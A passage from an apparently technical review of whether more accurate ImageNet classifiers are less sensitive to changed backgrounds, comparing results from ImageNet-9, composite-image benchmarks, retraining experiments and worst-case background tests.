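| XCiT-S24 | No | 82.6% | 49.9% | 47.0% | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| ReXNet-R | Yes | 82.6% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 7.3 | 0.29 |
| FocalNet-B | No | 83.8% | 52.9% | 51.5% | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| CAFormer-S36 | Yes | 85.8% | 59.1% | 54.1% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
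| PP-HGNetV2-B6 | Yes | 86.2% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 4.3 | 0.18 |
| MaxxViT-V2 | Yes | 86.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| EVA Giant | Yes | 88.9% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 4.4 | 0.18 |

The smaller drops are unlikely to be a ceiling effect. On ImageNet-9, accurate networks score around 90% on Mixed-Same, where a fixed decrease in log-odds lowers accuracy by only a few points. Here even the best classifiers score below 60%, and a given decrease in log-odds lowers accuracy by about the same number of points anywhere between 30% and 60%. The five weakest classifiers have an average decrease of about 0.40 in log-odds. A decrease of that size would lower MobileNetV3-Small's accuracy by about 8 points and EVA Giant's by about 10, but EVA Giant loses only 4.4 points.

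The drop in log-odds is less than half as large for the strongest classifiers as for the weakest. This is the clearest evidence so far that the smaller gap doesn't only reflect higher accuracy. It doesn't prove that the stronger classifiers give the background less weight, because the drop would also shrink if the evidence they get from the object varied more from image to image.

An average of about 50% can also include results that vary widely between objects. In Li's scoring, 118 ImageNet classes count as dog but only one counts as airplane. A classifier may therefore get nearly every dog right on any background, and the hardest background lowered accuracy on dogs by only 1.3 points. If the stronger classifiers also get nearly all the buses or cats right, a ceiling effect for those objects could explain part of the trend.

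Accuracy fell by 22.9 points for airplanes on buildings and 13.9 points for trucks on the sea, and these two pairings account for most of the average drop. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds, no remaining pairing lowered accuracy by more than 3.0 points. A classifier could therefore have a much smaller average drop just by getting better at recognising airplanes in front of buildings.

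### Helpful backgrounds and the order of classifiers

Li also used the first half of the classifiers to find the easiest pairing. Swapping only the backgrounds to go from the hardest pairing to the easiest raises accuracy by an average of 20.9 points for the five weakest classifiers in the table and 8.9 points for the four strongest. MobileNetV3-Small's accuracy rises from 23.2% to 44.1%, and EVA Giant's from 49.4% to 57.8%. The weaker classifiers therefore gain more from favourable backgrounds and lose more to unfavourable ones.

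If the stronger classifiers owed their higher scores to better use of backgrounds, we would expect some of them to fall behind when the backgrounds became misleading. Li checked for this. On the new photographs, one classifier was reliably more accurate than the other over all combinations in 79 of the 91 possible pairs. The more accurate classifier was not reliably more than 2 points behind on the hardest combination in any of these pairs, or in any of the 127 such pairs on the original photographs.

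Li's rule for a reversal is strict, so the absence of reversals doesn't mean the ranking is completely stable. Some pairs changed order by amounts too small or too uncertain to count. For example, ReXNet-R led FocalNet-B by 2.1 points over all combinations but trailed it by 3.8 points (90% interval 0.1 to 7.4) on the hardest pairing.

Accuracy on the hardest pairing also correlates strongly with ImageNet accuracy, at 0.93 on the probit scale, compared with 0.87 over all combinations and 0.66 on the easiest pairing. Helpful backgrounds therefore hide some of the differences between weak and strong classifiers that show up on misleading backgrounds. This is good evidence that the strong classifiers are better at recognising the objects themselves.

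### Extra training data at the top of the range

According to their published descriptions, 15 of the 20 classifiers in the second half were trained only on ImageNet. For these, Li found a mean drop of 7.2 points on the new photographs and 7.7 on the third set. For the five trained on additional data, the mean drops were 4.6 and 3.5. The difference was reliably above zero on all three sets of photographs.

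Those five classifiers include the four most accurate in the half, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra data from that of accuracy. The drop also shrinks as accuracy rises among the nine classifiers in the table that were trained on ImageNet alone (rank correlation about −0.77), so extra data isn't the only possible explanation for the trend. Extra data doesn't guarantee a small drop either. ReXNet-R, which had extra data, lost more than twice as many points as XCiT-S24, which has the same ImageNet accuracy.

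The overlap matters most at the highest accuracies. FocalNet-B, at 83.8%, is the most accurate classifier in the table trained on ImageNet alone. Every more accurate classifier in the table was also trained on other images, so we can't tell from the table what would happen to the gap if training on ImageNet alone produced classifiers that accurate.

### Signs of a floor

The drop shrinks mostly in the lower part of the accuracy range. The five classifiers below 77% lose 9.2 points on average, the five between 78% and 84% lose 4.9, and the four above 85% lose 4.0. Among the seven classifiers from 82.6% upwards, the rank correlation between accuracy and drop is only about −0.1. Li's correlations cover the full range, so they provide little evidence about whether the drop has stopped shrinking.

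That would fit a floor of a few points, but seven classifiers are too few to establish one. The 90% interval for a single classifier's drop extends about 3.5 points either way, more than most of the differences between the top classifiers. EVA Giant's drop was 1.7 points on the original photographs and 4.6 on the new ones. On the original photographs, EVA Giant and MaxxViT-V2 had the smallest drops of all the classifiers that passed the check, so the drop still seemed to be shrinking among the most accurate classifiers. The apparent floor on the new photographs may be due to chance in which pictures Li drew.

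A few more examples come from the first half of the classifiers. That half was used to choose the pairing, so its drops are more likely to be too large than too small. On the new photographs, ConvNeXt-XL lost 2.8 points, although it failed the pasting check. BEiT-3 Large, a transformer with an ImageNet accuracy of 87.5%, lost 0.4 points, the smallest drop of all 40 classifiers. Its interval runs from a gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 3.7.

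BEiT-3 Large still appears to use backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* also tested a BEiT-3 Large, along with ConvNeXts up to the same XL size, and all of them lost at least 9 points on the least related backgrounds. Its test has far more composites than Li's, so it can detect much smaller effects. The 95% interval for the drop excluded zero for every network, even after adjustment.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Li compares two sets of mostly mismatched backgrounds for eight kinds of object, while *How Far Is Too Far?* compares related backgrounds with unrelated ones for 918 classes. A network that treats the sea and a street as equally poor settings for a truck could do well on the first test and still lose a lot of accuracy on the second. Backgrounds also remain informative to such networks. Given five guesses, the best of the BEiT and ConvNeXt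 networks identified the missing object from the background alone in about 40% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

ImageNet-BG includes even fewer highly accurate networks. Only ConvNeXt-L falls clearly below the fixed penalty, even though EfficientNetV2-M has almost the same accuracy. Without ConvNeXt-L, Piekarek and Szyc's total losses would show a fairly constant penalty in log-odds from VGG-19 onwards, apart from the small networks and the transformer ViT-L.

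## Whether accuracy itself or the training explains the gap

Researchers can raise a network's accuracy only by changing its architecture, training data or training procedure, and these changes may also affect the background gap. If accuracy itself determined the gap, networks with equal accuracy would have about equal gaps regardless of their design or training, but on ImageNet-9 their gaps often differ.

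### Networks of equal accuracy

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 have similar ImageNet accuracies, 77.2% and 77.6%, but their background gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points. That 5.9-point difference is as large as the drop in the gap from MobileNet-v3 to DPN-92, whose ImageNet accuracies are 12 points apart.

Most of the difference is on mismatched backgrounds. ResNet-50 leads EfficientNet-b0 by 2.6 points on Mixed-Same and by 8.5 on Mixed-Rand. An inability to use backgrounds doesn't explain this lead, since ResNet-50 identifies the class from the background alone in 17.8% of images, compared with 11.9% for EfficientNet-b0.

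We can't tell from this pair whether the architecture or the training procedure matters, because Xiao and colleagues tested pretrained versions of both networks. The same problem affects the comparison of MobileNetV3 with VGG-19 on ImageNet-BG.

The five networks trained on IN-9L are more informative because one team trained them all with the same standard settings. Their gaps were nearly equal in log-odds, while the gaps of the ImageNet-trained networks varied much more. So with data and procedure fixed, architecture seems to change the gap mainly through its effect on accuracy. The close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the training procedure may cause much of the variation in the ImageNet group.

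However, *ResNet strikes back* (2021) argues that training every network with the same procedure is not enough to compare architectures fairly, because each may do best with a different one. The paper, which is about accuracy and not backgrounds, improves an ordinary ResNet-50 by changing only how it is trained.

### One architecture, two training sets

The gap can differ a lot between models with the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues found a gap of 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 14.3 points for one trained on IN-9L. For WRN-50x2, the difference between training sets is smaller but in the same direction.

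Xiao and colleagues first tested whether ImageNet's narrow classes could explain the gap. A lawn in the background can help a network classify an image as "dog", but it is little use for telling a beagle from a basset hound. Training on narrow classes might therefore force a network to rely on the object.

To find out, the team chose 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine broad ones, 144 in all. They then trained networks on the same photographs, with the labels grouped into anywhere from 144 classes down to nine. The gap was 13.3 points with 144 classes, 2.3 points smaller than with nine. Accuracy on Original was also lower with 144 classes, so in this experiment the less accurate network had the smaller gap, the reverse of the usual trend.

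The next test varied the number of training photographs from a quarter to four times the number in ImageNet-9's training set. With more photographs, accuracy rose on every version of the test images, but the gap stayed almost the same.

The team's full results are less clear. Training a ResNet-50 on the larger IN-9L set instead of ImageNet-9's own training photographs raised its accuracy on Original from 86.0% to 96.3% and reduced its gap from 20.2 to 14.3 points. The two comparisons used different learning rates and slightly different classes, which may explain why their results conflict.

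On the log-odds scale, the gap in the second comparison rose from 0.89 to 1.06. If it had stayed at 0.89, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced the gap to 11.4 points. More data made the network more accurate without making it less sensitive to backgrounds on this scale. This supports the view that the smaller gap only reflects higher accuracy, and the evidence comes from a single architecture, whereas the trend across the ten networks compares different ones.

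It is not yet known why the two ResNet-50s differ. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training images from other classes might be responsible. ImageNet has 630 classes outside the nine, and many share backgrounds with the nine. Water is strong evidence for fish when there are only nine classes, but with a thousand it could also indicate a boat, a pier or a snorkel, so the object itself becomes more useful for telling classes apart. No one has yet tested this explanation by adding the other classes while holding everything else fixed.

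### Training that makes the gap worse

The team also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. This didn't reduce the gap, although it does make networks robust to small changes in pixels.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) later found worse results when it compared ordinary networks with two kinds of adversarially trained ones. Nine of the ten networks trained against changes of limited total size (ℓ2) had larger background gaps than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained against changes of limited size at each pixel (ℓ∞). One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 had a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

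Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so we would expect lower accuracy alone to cause some of this increase. But the two kinds of training had different effects, and a modest loss of accuracy can't easily explain why the relative drop nearly doubled.

### Changing what backgrounds predict

The strongest evidence that training matters comes from experiments that change how backgrounds relate to labels. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9. The table compares four of these networks with the one trained on IN-9L.

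| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | −4.8 |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 14.3 |

Training on Mixed-Rand removes the gap but lowers accuracy on Original from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images, and less than two points from losing useful backgrounds, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, where backgrounds match the label, also scores only 75.0% on Original. The effect of losing useful backgrounds may be somewhat larger than this comparison suggests, since a Mixed-Same background matches only the broad class and may suit a different kind of bird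 or fish.

The Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand networks also provide the best available comparison at similar accuracy. They have the same architecture and training procedure, their training sets are the same size and were made by the same method, and their accuracies on Original differ by less than two points. Yet one has a gap of 23.0 points and the other has none, so accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't determine the size of the gap.

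How well backgrounds predict labels in training doesn't determine whether a matching background helps or hurts. In Mixed-Next, each object appears on a background from the next class, so the background predicts the label perfectly. A network trained on these images does worse when the background matches the object's class than when it is random, because the network has learned to associate each background with a different class.

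The Mixed-Rand network disregards backgrounds and also seems to have learned more about the objects, because backgrounds couldn't help it during training. It recognises 74.9% of objects on a black background, compared with 61.7% for the Mixed-Same network and 63.2% for the network trained on Original.

However, the IN-9L network, which was trained on four times as many ordinary photographs, is slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar backgrounds of Mixed-Rand images than the Mixed-Rand network, at 75.6% against 71.5%. It still has a large gap.

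### Retraining only the last layer

These experiments changed the whole network, so they don't show where in the network the reliance on backgrounds arises. It could be in the features, the measurements that a network computes from an image, or in the weights that turn the features into an answer. A ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 features, and its last layer scores each class by adding them up with different weights:

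score for class *c* = *b<sub>c</sub>* + *w<sub>c,1</sub>* *f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>c,2048</sub>* *f*<sub>2048</sub>

Some features respond mostly to the object and others mostly to the background. If the network had never learned good features for the object, changing the weights could not help much.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept all the features frozen, discarded the last layer and trained new nine-class layers on three sets of images:

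- ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, as a baseline
- Mixed-Rand composites
- an equal mixture of the two

The baseline scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on Mixed-Rand, so its features were good enough to recognise most objects without their backgrounds. The layers trained with composites did better on both tests and on objects pasted onto paintings, which they had not seen in training. The layer trained on the mixture lost only a little accuracy on Original. Only the layer's weights had changed, so a large part of the reliance on backgrounds must lie in those weights.

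In another test, the researchers gave each object several new backgrounds, including paintings and plain colours. The baseline kept its original answer in 87.5% of cases, and the layer trained on the mixture did so in 93.1%. This is a clear improvement, but more than half of the changed answers remain. Some probably come from the features, and others from cutting and pasting the objects.

The researchers also report how often each network named the class of the background instead of the object on Mixed-Rand images: 14.8% for the baseline and 11.2% for the layer trained on composites. The baseline figure is too high to be right as described, since a network with 86% accuracy makes mistakes on only 14% of images. The count probably includes images whose random background happens to come from the object's own class, about one in nine. If so, the share of images on which the background misled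 the network fell from around 4% to 1% or less.

An experiment on a simpler task makes the distinction between features and weights clearer. In Waterbirds, a set of composite images, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on its usual background. Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classified least accurately. A ResNet-50 scored 73.8% on the composites and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on grey, one percentage point higher. A network trained only on images with the usual background scored 94% on grey, but its worst-group accuracy on the composites was 38.4%.

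The team also found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds composite are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. At least for this task, this supports the calculation that multiplies the odds from the object and the background. Retraining the last layer in effect reduces the background's share of the sum.

In the ImageNet-9 baseline, ImageNet features with a new nine-class layer reached 86% on Mixed-Rand. Xiao and colleagues measured 76.3% for a ResNet-50 with its original 1,000-class layer, and 75.6% for the one trained on IN-9L. The ImageNet features may therefore be much better than the IN-9L features at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, and the 1,000-class layer may obscure this advantage because it can name things outside the nine classes. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may not have used the same copy of ResNet-50, and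 without a Mixed-Same score we can't tell how large the gap would be.

### Better labels for the same photographs

A network can also learn to rely on backgrounds because of how its training images are labelled. A standard training procedure crops each photograph at random and gives the crop the label of the whole picture. If a photograph of an ox includes a barn, a crop of the barn still has the label "ox". *Re-labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 8% of random crops contain no part of the labelled object. These crops train the network to name an object from its surroundings.

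Their remedy, ReLabel, gives each crop labels for what it actually shows:

1. A very accurate classifier, trained on a much larger collection of photographs, looks at each ImageNet photograph once and predicts classes for every cell of a 15-by-15 grid.
2. For each random crop, the procedure averages the predictions for the cells inside it.
3. The network trains on these averages in place of the original label, so a crop may count as partly ox and partly barn.

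The team tested the resulting ResNet-50s on ImageNet-9 composites with backgrounds chosen to cause mistakes.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 77.5% | 25.9% |
| ReLabel | 78.9% | 34.6% |
| ReLabel and CutMix | 80.2% | 34.1% |
| ReLabel, CutMix and extra photographs | 81.2% | 36.0% |

ReLabel raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points and accuracy on adversarial backgrounds by 8.7 points. Adding CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised ImageNet accuracy by another 1.3 points but did not raise accuracy on adversarial backgrounds. If accuracy itself were the cause, the similar ImageNet gain from CutMix should have helped on adversarial backgrounds too.

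Yun and colleagues credit the improvement to labels that depend on location. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They trained networks with only one of ReLabel's two properties (several labels per image, or labels that vary by location), and each property alone gave most of the gain on ImageNet, but they report no background scores for these networks. The labels also come from a classifier that learned from far more photographs than ImageNet contains, so a ResNet-50 trained on them benefits indirectly from extra data. Because the test has no version with matching backgrounds, some of the improvement could also come from recognising pasted objects better on any background.

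### Changing only the training objective

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 to compare three objectives for training a network without labels. The transformer, ViT-B/16, and the captioned training images are the same for all three. InfoNCE and SigLIP train the network to match each image with its caption and to distinguish that caption from wrong ones. The third objective, also called LeVLJEPA, uses no wrong captions. A simple classifier then learns the nine classes from each network's frozen features, using ordinary photographs.

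| Objective | Loss from Original to Mixed-Same | Total loss on Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 6.0 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| InfoNCE | 6.6 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 7.0 | 18.1 | 11.1 |

LeVLJEPA has the smallest total loss, but SigLIP has the smallest background gap. The gaps differ by only about one point, which is too little to be reliable with a test set of this size. Changing the training objective had much less effect here than changing what the backgrounds predicted. These networks are not supervised ImageNet classifiers, though, so the result may not apply to those classifiers.

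### What a correlation across downloaded networks can show

Most of the evidence that better classifiers have smaller gaps comes from pretrained networks that researchers downloaded. Li took his 40 from a public library, one from each architecture family. Any two of them can differ in design, size, training data and training procedure at once, and many of these differences also affect accuracy.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that extra training photographs raise accuracy by 4 points and reduce the gap by 3, while a better architecture raises accuracy by 4 points and leaves the gap alone. There are four possible networks:

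| Architecture | Extra photographs | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 76% | 10 |
| New | No | 80% | 10 |
| Old | Yes | 80% | 7 |
| New | Yes | 84% | 7 |

The correlation between accuracy and the gap is −0.71, even though improving the architecture doesn't change the gap. Developers tend to adopt all improvements together. If they therefore published only the first and last networks, the correlation would be −1.

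Li's networks have this problem, because the networks trained on extra data were mostly the more accurate ones. Comparing only the 15 networks trained on ImageNet alone removes that difference but leaves others. For example, two of the 15 were trained partly on another network's outputs (distillation). Their drops on the new photographs averaged 8.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the other 13. Two networks are too few to show that distillation makes the drop larger, but a correlation with accuracy doesn't account for this difference in training.

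Developers of the networks in such a library also reuse one another's training procedures and data, so 14 networks may provide much less evidence than 14 independent experiments.

Whatever its cause, the correlation is still useful for choosing among networks like Li's, because a more accurate one will probably lose less accuracy on badly matched backgrounds. It is also evidence against the idea that high accuracy requires greater vulnerability to misleading backgrounds. But a developer can't use it to predict whether a particular change that adds two points of ImageNet accuracy will reduce the gap. CutMix and ReLabel show that the effect can differ from one change to another.

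To separate the effect of accuracy from that of training, researchers would need to vary one part of the training at a time, repeat each run, and compare networks that end up equally accurate. *DECAF* (You, 2026) used a similar design. It fine-tuned six architectures, including ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, on each of four versions of ImageNet-9 (Original, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and Only-FG), with two runs per combination, for a total of 48 networks. The study's purpose was to test a method for interpreting how networks respond to altered images, not to find the cause of the gap. Repeating the design with different training procedures instead of different image sets could show how much of the gap depends on the procedure when the architecture and images stay the same.

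## How much of the loss comes from the way test images are made

Cutting out an object, resizing it and pasting it into another image can each cause errors even in a classifier that ignores backgrounds. If more accurate classifiers are less affected by this editing damage, their accuracy will drop less for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

### Splitting the total loss on ImageNet-9

The table splits the total loss of the ten networks from 2020 into two parts, the loss from Original to Mixed-Same and the background gap. The figures are in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues published.

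| Network | Training set | Original to Mixed-Same | Background gap | Total loss | Share lost before Mixed-Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 21.3 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 61% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 15.9 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 13.9 | 6.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| WRN-50x2 | ImageNet | 14.1 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 62% |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 11.4 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 59% |
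| AlexNet | IN-9L | 10.5 | 22.0 | 32.5 | 32% |
| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 9.0 | 17.3 | 26.3 | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 6.4 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 31% |
| WRN-50x2 | IN-9L | 6.6 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 34% |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 6.6 | 13.0 | 19.6 | 34% |

Among the ImageNet-trained networks, the total loss is 15.7 points smaller for DPN-92 than for MobileNet-v3. The background gap accounts for only 5.8 of those points. The other 9.9 come from a smaller loss between Original and Mixed-Same images, whose backgrounds still match the broad class. The improvement in total loss is therefore nearly three times the improvement in the background gap.

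In the IN-9L group, most of the improvement is in the gap. From AlexNet to VGG16-BN, the total loss falls by 12.9 points, and the gap accounts for 9.0 of them. Both groups were tested on the same images, so the loss from pasting also depends on the network, and probably on the scoring, because networks with 1,000 classes can predict classes outside the nine.

Within each group, the share of the loss that occurs before Mixed-Same hardly changes with accuracy. More accurate networks reduce both parts of the loss by roughly the same proportion, as we would expect if they were getting better at difficult images in general.

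In log-odds, the loss from Original to Mixed-Same doesn't shrink as networks get more accurate. It is 1.48 for MobileNet-v3 and 1.64 for DPN-92, and it nearly doubles from AlexNet (0.71) to VGG16-BN (1.39). One likely reason is that some composites are too poor for any network to recognise. If 5% of them are unrecognisable, a network that is right 98% of the time drops to about 93%, a loss of 1.3 in log-odds, while one that is right 80% of the time drops to 76%, a loss of 0.2. Poor composites therefore make accurate networks look worse on the log-odds scale, so the low total loss of ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-BG may understate how well it handles new backgrounds.

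### What cutting and pasting changes

Accuracy drops from Original to Mixed-Same partly because of faulty cut-outs and pasting artefacts, and partly because the object's own surroundings are gone. The second cause is a real background effect, so image processing does not account for the whole drop.

Xiao and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s, each on a single version of ImageNet-9, and the results give some idea of how much each cause matters. The next table shows four of these models, each tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

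| Version used for training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% |
| Only-FG (objects on black) | 84.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.5% |

A network trained on cut-outs recognises them almost as often as another network recognises whole photographs. The cut-outs must therefore keep most of the information about the object, although the black background makes the outline unusually clear, which may hide some of the damage. On Mixed-Same, accuracy is about ten points lower, even though the network was trained on such pictures and each background comes from a photograph of the same class. Finding the object against a busy background from another photograph seems to be harder than recognising it from a faulty cut-out.

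Accuracy on objects against black (Only-FG) also gives a rough split of the background gap into the gain from a matching background and the drop from a random one. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scores 89.9% on Mixed-Same, 84.1% on Only-FG and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, so compared with black, a matching background adds 5.8 points and a random one removes 8.5. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9's own, smaller set of photographs, the gain is 10.6 points and the drop is 9.7. The larger training set nearly halved the gain but reduced the drop only slightly.

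Black backgrounds are unfamiliar to the networks, but this split treats them as neutral. A network that does badly on them will appear to get more help from matching backgrounds and less harm from random ones. This bias probably affects the weaker network more.

### Object size in background-only images

Background-only images have a different flaw, because the covered patch shows roughly how large the object was. The network trained on Only-FG therefore did better on them than guessing, which would score 11.1%. It scored 23.6% when a black rectangle covered the object and 22.6% when a tiled patch did. The network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15% on both. Xiao and colleagues suggest that varied backgrounds made it harder for this network to learn to measure an object's size.

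An object's outline provides more information than its size alone. In the No-FG version of the images, the object is a black silhouette. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L classified 55.8% of these images correctly, compared with 34.0% when the whole bounding box was black. The network trained on the smaller set classified 42.2% and 32.9% correctly, so the network with more training data gained more than twice as much from the silhouette. Shape may not explain the whole difference, because a silhouette also leaves more of the background visible.

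Leakage weakens the evidence that stronger networks use backgrounds more. In the IN-9L group, background-only accuracy rises by 4.2 points from AlexNet to VGG16-BN, while patch size alone seems to add 11 or 12 points for a network that has learned to use it. The entire rise could therefore come from slightly better use of patch size. This problem affects the background gap much less, because the object is visible at the same size in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

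### Small objects and objects in corners

Many composites also change the size or position of the object. *Corner Cases* tests these changes separately:

1. Cut out the contents of an object's bounding box and fill the hole by inpainting.
2. Resize the object so that it covers a quarter, about a seventh or a sixteenth of the picture.
3. Paste it in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own inpainted background or a random one.

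The table gives results for centred objects that cover a quarter of the picture. The losses are differences between the published accuracies. For the last column, the researchers used a segmentation model to trace the object's outline and cut along that instead of the box.

| Network | Unaltered photographs | Own background | Random background | Loss from changing the background | Same loss with traced outlines |
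|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.8% | 16.6 | 23.9 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 22.5 | 26.9 |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 | 24.9 |

Accuracy falls by 6 to 13 points even when the object is on its own background, so resizing and pasting alone cause that much of the loss. The further loss from a random background doesn't consistently rise or fall with accuracy. ConvNeXt-Base is the most accurate network and loses the least, but it had extra training data. ResNet-50 is the least accurate, yet it loses less than the other three networks, which all use transformer layers.

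ConvNeXt-Base's lead depends on how the researchers cut out the objects. It loses less than half as much as Hiera when they use boxes, but all five networks lose between 23.9 and 27.6 points when they use traced outlines. A box includes some of the original background around the object, and ConvNeXt-Base may be better at using it. The traced outlines are also flawed, because the segmentation model often failed on small or thin objects such as insects.

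Shrinking the object lowers accuracy more than moving it does. When the object shrinks from a quarter to a sixteenth of the picture, ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy drops from 79.8% to 59.6% on original backgrounds and from 67.4% to 20.2% on random ones. Moving an object that fills a quarter of the picture from the centre of a random background to the corner lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy by 6.5 points and barely changes ResNet-50's. At the smallest size, replacing the original background with a random one lowers ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy more than ResNet-50's (39.5 points against 34.0), partly because ResNet-50 is already less accurate on original backgrounds.

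*Corner Cases* also compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained without data augmentation and one with several kinds, including CutMix. Augmentation raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. But for quarter-sized objects in the centre, it also raised the accuracy lost from changing the background from 19.3 to 27.8 points.

### Average and worst-case backgrounds

The background gap measures the average accuracy lost to random backgrounds, which can be far smaller than the loss from the worst background. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L classifies 75.6% of Mixed-Rand images correctly, but Xiao and colleagues could make it misclassify 87.5% of the objects by choosing the background.

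The two figures can both be true because the worst case tests each object on thousands of backgrounds and counts a failure if any one of them misleads the network. Suppose that each object is placed on 3,600 backgrounds from the other eight classes, and that each background has an independent 1 in 1,700 chance of misleading the network. The average harm would be negligible, but about 88% of objects would have at least one background that misled the network.

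Different real backgrounds often mislead the classifier on the same objects, so a few backgrounds cause most of the errors. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect". At least one of the insect backgrounds did so for 66.6% of them, which is not much more.

It is still unclear whether more accurate networks resist the worst backgrounds better, because each published comparison covers only a few networks. One comparison appears in *Rethinking Spatial Dimensions of Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced PiT, a transformer that reduces the resolution of its internal representation in stages, as a ResNet does.

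| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50, better training | 79.0% | 32.7% |
| ViT-S | 79.8% | 17.6% |
| PiT-S | 80.8% | 21.0% |

Better training helped ResNet-50 a good deal, but both transformers did worse than either ResNet despite their higher ImageNet accuracy. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) also found a ViT less robust to background changes than a ResNet-50, although the ViT did better than BiT, a family of large ResNets trained on more data. We can't tell how much of these differences comes from the pasting because there are no scores for matching backgrounds. Li's hardest pairing was tested on many more networks, but it is the same for all of them and doesn't use the worst background for each object.

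Backgrounds can lower accuracy far more than random ones do, even if they aren't chosen separately for each object. *Corner Cases* took backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify without the object, such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, and pasted in objects from classes it could rarely identify that way, mostly dog breeds. For quarter-sized objects in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base lost 37.8 points, compared with 12.4 on random backgrounds, and ResNet-50 lost 43.8, compared with 16.6. The two tests used different objects, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *ImageNet-E* (2023), a benchmark of edited ImageNet pictures, reports a drop of 13.34 points from changed backgrounds and up to 35.52 when the new background was a busy texture such as leopard print.

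### How the choice of backgrounds affects the verdict

In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen (2025) studied how to choose test backgrounds, since there are far too many to test them all. They trained 250 networks on ImageNet-9 and usually tested each object on 32 backgrounds. For each network, they drew heat maps of how much its outputs varied between backgrounds more or less related to the original picture. Three machine learning practitioners then used the maps to judge whether each network was robust to background changes, borderline or not robust.

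| How the backgrounds were chosen | Share of neurons activated | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Most similar to the original picture | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Spread evenly over degrees of similarity | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| By keywords from CLIP, an image–text model | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| By keywords that often occur together | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The share of neurons activated is a proxy for how varied the test is. Agreement is 1 if the judges always give the same verdict and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. With random backgrounds, the test was varied, but the judges often disagreed about the same network. They nearly always agreed with the most similar backgrounds, but that test was too narrow to be of much use.

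The last method, which Liao and Chen recommend, starts with things visible in the original picture, such as sky and trees, and adds things that often appear with them in other photographs, such as water or a field road. The backgrounds therefore range from closely to loosely related. This method gave the best balance of variety and agreement, but three people can agree on a wrong verdict if they misread a heat map in the same way.

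Liao and Chen's comparison of four networks with the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy is more relevant to the background gap. The judges passed one, called one borderline and failed two. One of the failed networks gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the neurons that responded most to the object by itself were inconsistent when the background changed. Two networks with equal background gaps could differ in the same way. But Liao and Chen didn't compare the verdicts with ImageNet accuracy, so their results don't show whether more accurate networks pass more often.

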